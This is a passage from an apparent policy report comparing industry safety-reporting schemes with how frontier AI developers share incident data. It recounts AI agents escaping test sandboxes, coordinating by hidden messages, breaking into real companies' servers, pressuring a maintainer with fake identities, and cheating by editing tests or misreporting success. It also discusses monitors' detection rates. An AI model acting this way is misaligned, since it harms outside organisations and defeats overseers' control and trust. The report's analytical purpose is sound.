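The large freight railroads gave two main reasons for staying out of C3RS. They already had their own confidential hotlines and review teams, which they said let them act quickly on close calls, according to a statement in Railway Age. They also wanted to keep the right to discipline workers in some cases. After a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, all seven railroads promised to join, but talks then stalled over discipline. The railroads feared that workers would use reports to escape punishment for repeated violations, while the unions feared that any exception would deter people from reporting. Delta's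 and American's pilots had withdrawn from ASAP over much the same issue. In 2024, Norfolk Southern became the first large freight railroad to begin a trial after East Palestine, with about 1,000 workers.

The evidence that C3RS improves safety is encouraging but limited. The Federal Railroad Administration reported that derailments had decreased at one pilot site by the middle of the trial. But a single site can improve for many reasons, including other changes that managers who volunteer for a pilot may be making at the same time. HSToday reported that participating railroads told GAO they had more safety information and a better safety culture, but these railroads had chosen to join, so they were likely to think well of the program. A Federal Railroad Administration review (2026) of a pilot at one large railroad was meant to document how the pilot worked and suggest improvements, so it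 adds little evidence on whether C3RS prevents accidents.

GAO judged that the FRA and NASA analyzed the reports well but communicated the results poorly. Most of what they learned went only to railroads already in the program. NASA lists rapid system-wide alerts and a public database among the important characteristics of ASRS, and C3RS was weak on both. GAO's advice to publish more seems right. Restricting the results to members could give railroads a reason to join, but with more than 95% of railroads outside the program, it evidently wasn't a strong one.

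### Hospitals

The closest copy of ASRS in medicine was the Patient Safety Reporting System, which NASA agreed in 2000 to run for the Department of Veterans Affairs. Staff at the department's hospitals could report a mistake or a near miss to NASA, which removed the names. The department already had an internal system in which hospital teams investigated such events, so NASA offered a second channel for people who did not trust the first. All the hospitals belonged to one owner, so the system tested confidential reporting but not sharing among rivals. It has since closed, and there is no clear evidence that it made patients safer.

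Congress set up a much broader system in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The act lets hospitals and doctors send reports and analyses of errors to a *patient safety organization*, a federally listed body that collects such material from several providers and advises them. Health insurers and the agencies that license or regulate hospitals cannot run one.

The law gives this material the protection that airlines failed to obtain for ASAP reports in the Lexington crash case. Lawyers for an injured patient generally can't demand it in discovery or use it at trial, in state or federal court. A hospital may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record or anything the hospital collects separately for another purpose.

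Hospitals and patients soon disagreed about where that exception begins. Many states require hospitals to keep incident reports, and some hospitals put those reports into the protected system. In 2014 the Kentucky Supreme Court ruled in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* that a hospital could not use the federal privilege to withhold information that state law required it to record. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of "adverse medical incidents", and in 2017 the state's supreme court held in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* that the federal law did not override it. The federal health department had taken a similar view of mandatory records in its 2016 guidance.

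These decisions are defensible, because otherwise a hospital could send a patient safety organization a copy of a record it was already required to keep, and so hide that record. But they left hospitals less certain about which reports were safe to share.

In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals in Medicare worked with a patient safety organization. Participation was far higher than in C3RS, although a provision of the Affordable Care Act had given larger hospitals a reason to join. Nearly all the participating hospitals considered the arrangement valuable. Hospitals that stayed out often thought it duplicated their other safety work.

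About a hundred patient safety organizations hold hospitals' safety data, rather than a single organization like MITRE or NASA, and they have not all recorded events in the same format. The law provided for a national network of databases to combine their records, but the government did not publish data from it until 2019, 14 years after the law passed. Rare hazards could therefore go unnoticed, as they could among airlines before ASIAS.

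Nobody has shown that the 2005 law reduced harm to patients. The inspector general's reviewers examined samples of medical records, so their findings didn't depend on anyone's willingness to report harm. They found that about 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered some harm from their care in October 2008, before the new organizations were well established, and 25% in October 2018. The two reviews used somewhat different criteria, and harm might have risen without the law, but a large national improvement would probably have been visible.

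### Which features went with success

| | Cars (PARTS) | Railroads (C3RS) | Hospitals (2005 law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms taking part | 13 carmakers; participants have about 90% of US sales | 23 of nearly 800 in 2022 | 59% of acute-care hospitals in 2019 |
| Neutral holder | MITRE | NASA | About 100 separate organizations |
| Legal shield | Agreements and anonymity; no law of its own | Agreements among railroad, unions and FRA | Federal privilege in court, with disputed limits |
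| Exposure data | Mileage for some models; a substitute for the rest | Not part of the reports | Not part of the reports |
| Power to act | Carmakers can redesign; NHTSA can write rules | Team recommends; managers decide | Organization advises; hospital decides |

PARTS did best on both participation and measurement. All three industries have a neutral party hold the data, so neutrality alone can't explain the difference. The strength of legal protection doesn't explain it either, since hospitals have the strongest protection but no demonstrated benefit.

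The number of firms probably matters, since thirteen carmakers can sit on one board and thousands of hospitals cannot. Yet seven railroads carry most American rail freight, and they could have formed an equally small group. The main difference is that the railroads would have had to agree not to punish employees for mistakes described in close-call reports, whereas the carmakers' build records don't implicate anyone. The carmakers also paid no fee, and the published results could not embarrass any one of them.

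PARTS could calculate how much a feature helped because it had exposure data and crash records that police keep independently of carmakers. C3RS and the patient safety organizations rely on voluntary reports, which, like those sent to ASRS, can't show a trend.

None of the three has a body like CAST, in which competitors choose a remedy together and track whether each member carries it out. A carmaker that learns from PARTS that its emergency braking is below average can decide for itself whether to improve it, and it doesn't have to tell the other members what it decides.

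## What frontier AI developers already share

Frontier AI developers already share some safety information, mostly about people who might attack or misuse their models. They share little about mistakes the models make in ordinary work. Six large companies share information under a confidential agreement from 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and outside organizations have tested models from both. Two schemes more ambitious than these emerged in the second half of 2026, but both were still plans when last reported.

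Five questions help compare these channels with the aviation programs: who sends information, what they send, who receives it, what protects the sender, and who acts on the information.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry body for companies that develop frontier AI. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of their models. The participants so far are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that they send one another:

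1. *Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws.* Examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
2. *Threats*, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorized access to it. A company might describe who was behind an attack and what method they used.
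3. *Capabilities of concern*, meaning things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale. The examples are capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and model autonomy.

A company that receives information may use it for nine purposes, all tied to safety or security. These include improving its safeguards, tests and systems for detecting attacks, and checking its own models for the same flaw. The company may also use the information in training, for example to generate artificial examples that close a known safety gap.

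Airlines agree by custom not to compete on safety, and this list is a contractual version of that custom. Advertising is not among the nine permitted uses, so a company that learned of a jailbreak of a rival's model could not use it to win the rival's customers. The restriction is harder to enforce when a company uses the information for training, because a model that resists manipulation is both safer and a better product.

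The Forum has built legal and technical systems to keep the exchange confidential, protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. Companies that receive the information decide for themselves how to respond.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, such as a question about how a virus spreads, which might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. In May the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and reported that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It did not say how many items were shared or describe a particular fix, so outsiders have less evidence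 of the exchange's effect than they have for NASA's alerts, because NASA has published how many of those led to a change.

This agreement covers misbehavior only in part. It lists model autonomy, but as a capability, meaning something a model can do rather than something it has done. A finding that a model could copy itself to another computer would probably qualify, but a log of the times it exceeded its permissions might not. The first category is broader and includes weaknesses that compromise a model's "intended functionality". A company could argue that a tendency to cheat on tasks is such a weakness, but the category's examples all concern attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. The agreement does not list ordinary reliability failures, such as inventing a citation or deleting the wrong file.

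The Forum deliberately keeps the scope narrow, arguing that a few well-defined risks bring together the teams working on them and give those teams information they can use. PARTS, the carmakers' partnership, also began with limited data and added mileage later, so the Forum's scope could widen too. But the Forum's announced plans are mostly to add participants and channels. It wants to bring in other frontier developers and is exploring what to share with governments.

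### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. *Information sharing* is an ongoing, usually voluntary exchange from which all sides hope to learn. *Incident reporting* is a formal notice to a government authority about an event that meets a set definition, normally because a law or an agreement requires it. *Incident response* is the urgent work of containing an incident and recovering from it.

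Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software tools, breaks into a hospital's network. The developer's security team responds by cutting off the agent's access and helping the hospital recover. The developer reports the incident by notifying an authority, if the law requires it. It shares safety data by telling other developers how the agent got past its controls. Aviation separates reporting from sharing in much the same way. An airline must notify the NTSB of an accident, but it volunteers its data to ASIAS.

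The Frontier Model Forum says voluntary sharing generally suits near misses and other minor events better than mandatory reporting. It warns that a broad legal duty to report would make serious cases harder to spot among trivial ones and discourage companies from volunteering early signs of trouble. It also warns that companies will hold back if taking part in a sharing program can itself trigger a duty to report.

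Aviation mostly supports this position, since NASA relies on people to explain their mistakes voluntarily, but US law does require airlines to report some near misses, such as serious runway conflicts. The Forum's members would also have to obey any mandatory rules, so they have an interest in keeping those rules narrow.

The Forum also advises leaving near misses to voluntary channels, but its own voluntary exchange does not include them as a category. A near miss could be shared there only if it also revealed a flaw, a threat or a dangerous capability.

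Developers also lack a common definition of an AI incident, so two companies could promise to share all their incidents and disclose different kinds of events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents, but notes that there was no consensus on the definition as of July 2025.

### The SAFE exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposal from the Open Secure AI Alliance, would explicitly cover near misses. Technology companies formed the alliance on July 27, 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The alliance published the draft proposal on August 4. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Hugging Face helped write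 it, along with the chipmaker NVIDIA, the network company Cisco, the security firm CrowdStrike and the software company Red Hat.

The draft invites a much wider group than the Forum does. Besides AI developers, it includes companies that use AI models, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the main duties. A member would have to report an incident in which an AI system:

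- enters or exploits someone else's system without authorization
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to keep the prompts, a record of the agent's steps, its use of tools, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. Intent would not affect the duty to report. If an agent attacked a real company because it treated the target as part of a simulation, the member could offer that as an explanation but would still have to report the attack.

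The table combines the deadlines given by Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organizations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

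One of the Forum's concerns is that short deadlines produce unreliable accounts if they are set on the assumption that a company has already found the cause. Staged deadlines partly address this, since a first report after four business days can be useful if it states only what happened.

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, cites NASA's reporting system as a precedent for SAFE, and Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA executive, told Axios that SAFE was modeled on it. But reporting to NASA is voluntary, and its public database names no one. SAFE's rules look more like those for airline accidents. After an accident, an airline is legally required to notify the NTSB promptly and preserve the evidence, and the findings become public. SAFE's duties, however, would apply only to companies that chose to join.

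Boitano also compared the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools, to a flight recorder that experts could examine after an accident. The comparison fits the NTSB's investigations better than NASA's work, because NASA's analysts don't use flight recordings and are not allowed to check a report with other people. A harness can keep an exact record of what an agent did, while a pilot's report depends on memory.

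SAFE would look for failures that recur across incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. Its reviews would cover the model, its safeguards and tools, the people supervising it and the outside software it depends on. According to the Linux Foundation, it could also publish tests, detection rules and model configurations for others to use. Like NASA, it could not make anyone adopt them. Members would have no formal safe harbor, and the alliance is relying on the existing habit in cybersecurity of sharing information about threats.

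### Who would run SAFE, and who has joined

The draft calls for independent governance in which no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers".

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official who once reported his own mistake to NASA, objects to this arrangement in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. NASA is a public body with no commercial interest, and SAFE has no equivalent. Accascina wants public institutions, such as the OECD, to help define what counts as an incident before the founding companies' habits become fixed. The OECD already monitors AI incidents and has worked on a common reporting framework.

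A private body can also hold the data. MITRE is a private nonprofit, and both airlines and carmakers give it their records. Neither NASA nor MITRE competes with contributors or punishes them, and SAFE could meet that standard if its staff and funding were independent enough.

Accascina's second objection, about publication, is stronger. The draft allows SAFE to publish findings subject to safety considerations, and a company could easily describe an embarrassing finding as dangerous. Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential but making the lessons public, with narrow exceptions that someone outside the company can review. The railroads' reporting system took the opposite approach, and most of its lessons reached only the railroads that were already taking part.

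SAFE's more immediate problem is membership. The alliance had more than 120 members in August, but SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined. Meta is also absent from the list of partners in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. Of the six companies in the Forum's exchange, only Microsoft and Amazon are on the list. Amazon joined on the day the draft came out, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. The list also includes SpaceXAI, Mistral and Cohere, which train large models. Because SAFE is still a draft, joining the alliance does not commit any of these companies to SAFE's reporting duties.

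The main change since August is that the alliance has moved from NVIDIA, which started it, to the Linux Foundation. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported the move on September 2 in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, and the Linux Foundation (2026) made its own announcement on September 14. Goodtech's *NVIDIA confie son alliance de sécurité IA à la Linux Foundation* (2026) presents this as a move to neutral governance after OpenAI and Anthropic had declined to take part. SAFE itself has advanced less, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still lists it as a request for comments.

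The move makes it harder to object that a chip supplier runs the alliance. But the alliance promotes open models, whose files anyone can download and run, and NVIDIA argued against blanket restrictions on them in its founding statement. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed models. They might hesitate to send accounts of their worst failures to a group on the other side of a policy dispute, despite the draft's promise to treat open and closed systems alike. They would probably be more willing to report to SAFE if it were separate from the alliance.

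### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The three largest absentees, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are developing a standards organization together. OpenAI confirmed this on September 15, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called in July for an American organization, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before their release.

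The planned body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The plan includes standards for reporting safety incidents, testing models before release and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The reports do not explain which incidents a company would have to disclose, who would see that information or what the Authority could do to a company that broke the rules.

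The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that they were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had discussed candidates for chief executive but had not announced one.

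FINRA is a poor model for confidential reporting because it can fine and expel brokers, so a broker who admits a violation to it risks punishment. The FAA put pilots in the same position in 1975, and NASA took over the reports within a year. If the Authority gains the power to punish, it would be better for a separate body to receive reports of near misses. FINRA also answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Authority would lack that safeguard.

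Smaller competitors worry instead about who writes the rules. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, agrees that AI needs rules but accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A body that started with three members could partly answer this objection by opening its working groups early. CAST included manufacturers, unions and regulators as well as airlines, which made it harder for the largest airlines to write the rules for everyone.

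### Reports from users and researchers

People outside the developers also find problems with AI models. FLARE-AI, a free tool released in 2026, lets anyone report a flaw or incident in any general-purpose AI system. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) explains that an attack that works on one model will often work on others. A conscientious researcher may therefore need to report it to a dozen organizations, and filling in all their forms could take a day or more.

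A researcher using FLARE-AI fills in one form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. The software suggests which developers, security agencies and incident databases should receive the report, and the researcher chooses among them. Each recipient then decides what to do with it. The tool has no equivalent of NASA's analysts. When FLARE-AI was released, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly.

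Zhu and colleagues developed the tool with 49 experts from 32 organizations, and consulted Anthropic and Google. They also compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that they collected different information, sorted harms into incompatible categories and had different rules on what they could pass on. MITRE solved a milder version of this problem for ASIAS, but AI has no organization that translates reports from all the existing systems into common categories.

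MITRE runs a smaller program for AI. Since October 2024 it has accepted reports of incidents involving AI systems, removed identifying details and shared the results with a group of trusted contributors. The program focuses on security because it grew out of MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI. It lets companies report to a neutral organization that has long experience pooling rivals' data, but it does not collect routine records of how frontier models behave.

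The organizers of the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, had hoped that companies would contribute their own cases, because companies have the engineers and records to explain a failure. After eight years, the network of contributors has not developed as the organizers wanted, and they blame companies' fear of lawsuits.

How much these channels leave out is easiest to see with examples. The table applies their published terms to three invented events.

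| Event | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE draft | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt gets several models to give dangerous advice about a virus | Covered as a jailbreak | No clear duty to report | Anyone who finds it can report it |
| An agent leaves a test and enters another company's server | Covered if it reveals a flaw or a dangerous capability | Member must report it | Anyone who knows of it can report it |
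| A coding agent deletes a failing test and tells the user that the program works | Not listed, though a company could call it a weakness | No clear duty to report | A user who notices can report it |

The third event most closely resembles an unstable approach. It usually does no lasting harm, it could happen often enough for its rate to be measured, and a developer that changed its training would want to know whether that rate had fallen. Developers also have the least obligation to share it. According to SiliconANGLE, SAFE would accept reports of agent misbehavior, so a member could volunteer such a case, but the duties Axios lists concern security.

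### Tests by rivals and outside evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic have shared results on misbehavior and ordinary reliability, but only for publicly available models. In the summer of 2025, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Each gave the other access with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August.

Anthropic tested both companies' models for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found some in every one it tested except OpenAI's o3. OpenAI tested how often models invented facts. In one test, Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more errors.

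This exchange went further than the Forum's agreement because it covered ordinary mistakes and the companies named each other in public. Both let their names appear beside unflattering results, which no airline does in ASIAS. But each company chose its own tests and handed over no internal records. The exercise tested the models in artificial situations, so it could not show how often they failed when customers used them. It also involved only two companies on one occasion, so it is more useful as evidence that rivals can cooperate than as a measure of how their models compare today.

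Outside organizations test frontier models too. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do, has evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo Research, which looks for deception by models, has tested OpenAI's models.

None of the four aviation programs works like this. The evaluators resemble inspectors, but they have no legal power and the developer decides how much access they get. Because the developer does not choose which failures to share, an evaluator may notice a problem that the developer has missed or would prefer not to mention. The developer still decides whether to fix the problem, although publication adds some pressure to do so.

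An evaluator that tests models from rival companies could spot a failure that appears in both companies' models, which neither company could do alone. That would be the start of a pattern, much like two airlines sending similar events to ASIAS. The evaluator could warn one company about a failure it had seen in the other's models only if its agreements with both allowed it.

### Aviation's functions and their AI counterparts

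Flight-data monitoring has a partial counterpart inside individual companies. Uber, for example, uses a system that reconstructs what an AI agent did, from the user's prompt through the agent's reasoning and tool use to the outcome. According to NVIDIA, it covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 devices. Uber has released key parts of the software, but it built the system to detect security threats, and releasing the software does not share the records it produces.

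The table compares the aviation programs with the AI channels by function. SAFE and the Standards Authority count only as proposals.

| Function | Aviation program | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Let staff report their own mistakes in confidence to an outside body | ASRS | None designed for staff; FLARE-AI accepts reports from anyone |
| Waive penalties for people who report | ASRS | None |
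| Warn others about a specific hazard | ASRS | Frontier Model Forum, for attacks and dangerous capabilities; SAFE (proposed) |
| Measure ordinary operations routinely | Flight-data monitoring | Some companies' internal monitoring, such as Uber's |
| Pool rivals' records of ordinary operations to find rare hazards | ASIAS | None |
| Show each company how it compares with the pool | ASIAS | None; OpenAI and Anthropic compared some models in 2025 |
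| Choose remedies jointly | CAST | None in operation; SAFE and the Standards Authority (proposed) |
| Track whether every member carries out an agreed remedy | CAST | None; SAFE would ask for a repair update only after a member's own incident |

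## Whether AI misbehavior can be counted and compared

A pool like ASIAS would help AI developers little if their models went wrong in unrelated ways, or if nobody could compare one company's count of misbehavior with another's. Pooling data is also harder for models than for aircraft because models may behave differently when they detect signs of a test, and developers replace them every few months.

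### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026 three organizations discovered that AI agents they were testing had acted against outsiders. The tests were cybersecurity exercises in which an agent has to break into a practice target. The organizations had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

OpenAI's agents got onto the internet on July 8 through a flaw in a server that supplied them with software. They searched for the answers to their test, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

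On July 19 an alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, though it did not yet suspect a link to the attack on Hugging Face. A day later it found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had known about the attack for four days while OpenAI held the attackers' logs. OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

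OpenAI had also missed earlier signs and, like United before the crash of TWA 514, treated a warning as a local problem. By late May an internal team had seen agents leaving one another messages on the server and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 responders traced a security alert to the test and advised that it could continue. On July 5 they found that agents had taken control of the server and shut it down, but the managers in charge of incidents did not realize how much the messages mattered. Testing resumed on July 7, the day before the agents found another way out.

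OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 past test runs. It found six runs, making up three incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The earliest dated from April. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a partner's test environment was mistakenly left online. Anthropic reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

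The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, discovered a case of AI misbehavior on July 28, when it noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI later scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

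Anthropic had identified all three of its incidents by July 24 but did not publish its account until July 30. AISI's agents began to misbehave on July 25, so a confidential alert on July 24 could have reached AISI in time. It might not have changed anything, since OpenAI's disclosure was already public and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider that choice as models improved.

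The immediate causes differed. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw, Anthropic's used a connection left open by mistake, and AISI's had permission to go online. But two contributing factors recurred, one of which was a task that looked impossible. OpenAI's test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. In AISI's case, a faulty prompt had convinced some agents that no legitimate solution existed.

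The other was contact between agents that were supposed to work separately. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At AISI, one agent left public offers to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

Models from rival companies also misbehaved in AISI's test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Developers evidently do face the same hazards, at least in cybersecurity tests with safeguards off. The incidents are weaker evidence about how models behave in ordinary work.

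### What to count and what to divide by

An airline can calculate its unstable approaches per flight, because all airlines mean much the same thing by a flight. For AI, several units of exposure could take the place of the flight.

| Unit | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | Clear start and end, usually one takeoff and one landing | Length varies, though much of the risk is near the ground |
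| Conversation | Easy to count in very large numbers | Many give the model no tools, so it has few permissions to exceed |
| Agent task | Has a goal, tools and a log | May last seconds or days |
| Training run | The developer can record everything | Contains a vast number of attempts, and the model changes as it goes |

The agent task is the closest match to a flight. Its main weakness is that tasks vary in length. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the forbidden exchange of messages the longer they were allowed to reason. A developer whose customers set day-long tasks could therefore have a higher rate of misbehavior per task than a rival with an identical model and shorter tasks. Reporting hours of work as well as tasks would show this difference in length.

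Within a training run, the sensible unit for counting misbehavior is a single attempt at a task. OpenAI reviewed millions of attempts after the incident and only then found that cheating had become more common as training went on. An airline would look for the same kind of trend in its flight data.

Developers also need to agree on what counts as one event. AISI's case could be counted as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. Anthropic counted three incidents in six runs. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, records them all as a single event.

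Even when both organizations count runs, their rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, although Mythos 5 was involved in both. AISI's rate was 10 in 122, or 8%, and Anthropic's was 6 in 141,006, or about 0.004%. AISI ran one hard challenge with open internet access, whereas Anthropic searched every past run in which Claude could have got online. Differences between rates in a shared pool would therefore mostly reflect which test each organization had run.

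Some AI misbehavior can be defined as clearly as an exceedance in flight data. Software can detect that an agent has contacted an address outside an approved list, used a password nobody gave it, or edited the tests it was supposed to pass. Misleading a user is harder to detect, because someone has to judge what the agent knew and what the user understood.

Developers and evaluators increasingly leave such judgments to another AI model. For a July 2026 study of cheating, AISI had a model read each agent's reasoning and actions and flag anything outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI treats the results as minimum estimates because the model may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that its own figures depend on what its current review tool can detect.

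### A minimal shared record

A common format for these events is feasible. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts and converts them into one format. A language model sorts them into 14 categories and grades the harm, rating it severe in 121 cases. Nobody has verified the complaints, and nobody knows how many tasks they came from. Like reports to NASA, they can reveal a hazard but not its rate.

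Developers could supply the missing number. A minimal record might look like this, with an invented example.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Family and version, in code |
| Setting | Customer use (not staff use, testing or training) |
| Task | Programming, 40 minutes, 210 actions |
| Access and safeguards | User's files, no internet, standard safeguards |
| Event | Edited a test it had been told to leave alone |
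| Severity | Recoverable |
| Detection | Monitor version 7, confirmed by a person |
| Contributing factors | No legitimate solution existed |
| What stopped it | The user noticed |
| Exposure, sent monthly | Tasks and hours of this kind that the same monitor checked |

The setting and safeguards distinguish an agent working for a customer from one being tested with its protections off. The exposure line lets readers calculate a rate from individual accounts.

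Suppose two developers each send in a month of these records. If events are independent, the 95% range for each count is about the count plus or minus twice its square root.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks checked | 2,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Confirmed events | 400 | 150 |
| Rate per 100,000 tasks | 20 | 30 |
| 95% range | 18–22 | 25–35 |
| Share of events the monitor catches | 40% | 90% |
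| Corrected rate per 100,000 | 50 | 33 |

B looks clearly worse on the reported rates. With a tenth as many tasks, the ranges would be about 14–26 and 15–45, which overlap too much to tell the two apart. But more data can't correct for A's weaker monitor, which misses most misbehavior. After correction, A has the higher rate, so a pool that used uncorrected rates would reward A for weak monitoring.

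A neutral body could measure how much each monitor catches by running both on the same logs, in which people had already marked the events. AISI checked its own monitor against logs marked like this. The correction would still be approximate, because a monitor that does well on known kinds of misbehavior may miss a new one.

The ranges are also too narrow if one event leads to another. An unstable approach in Denver doesn't cause one in Boston, but a discovery that one of OpenAI's agents posted could help hundreds of others. Four of the six runs that Anthropic found involved the same scenario and the same victim. Analysts would have to group linked events before calculating a range, which would leave them with fewer independent events than the raw count.

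### What a public ranking measures

Another way to compare developers is to give every model the same test. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests models for cheating. It puts each of 20 models through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%.

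Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that was told to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using.

The choice of scenarios could easily change the order near the top. If all 25 count equally, replacing one can move a model's average by up to 4 percentage points, more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% is also uncertain, with a 95% range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Neither the choice of scenarios nor this uncertainty could explain a gap as large as the one between 4.1% and 62.8%.

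Measured rates of misbehavior can depend more on definitions than on the models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, a second study found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and Kouremetis's own audit found it in 37.1% of passes. The audits used different models and methods, but the choice of denominator alone makes a large difference. In Kouremetis's data, models passed on 41.5% of attempts and passed without cheating on 26.1%. Passes by cheating were therefore 15.4% of all attempts, but 37.1% of passes.

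The instructions and software around a model also affect how often it misbehaves. Kouremetis found that strict warnings cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% on average, although four models cheated more after a warning. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models attacked systems outside their test less than a hundredth as often when they had the instructions and software that customers get. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst models on Gray Swan's list. A ranking of bare models may therefore give little information about the products that people buy.

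A low cheating score also doesn't mean that a model is safe in other ways. Google's newest models were among the strongest on tests of whether hidden instructions in a document or web page can hijack an agent. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, then came first on Gray Swan's list. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or the two tests may measure different things.

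Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to developers. Its tracker resembles a simulator session, in which every pilot flies the same exercise. Airlines learn a lot from simulators, but they also record ordinary flights because crews meet conditions that no instructor thought to include.

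### Models that suspect a test

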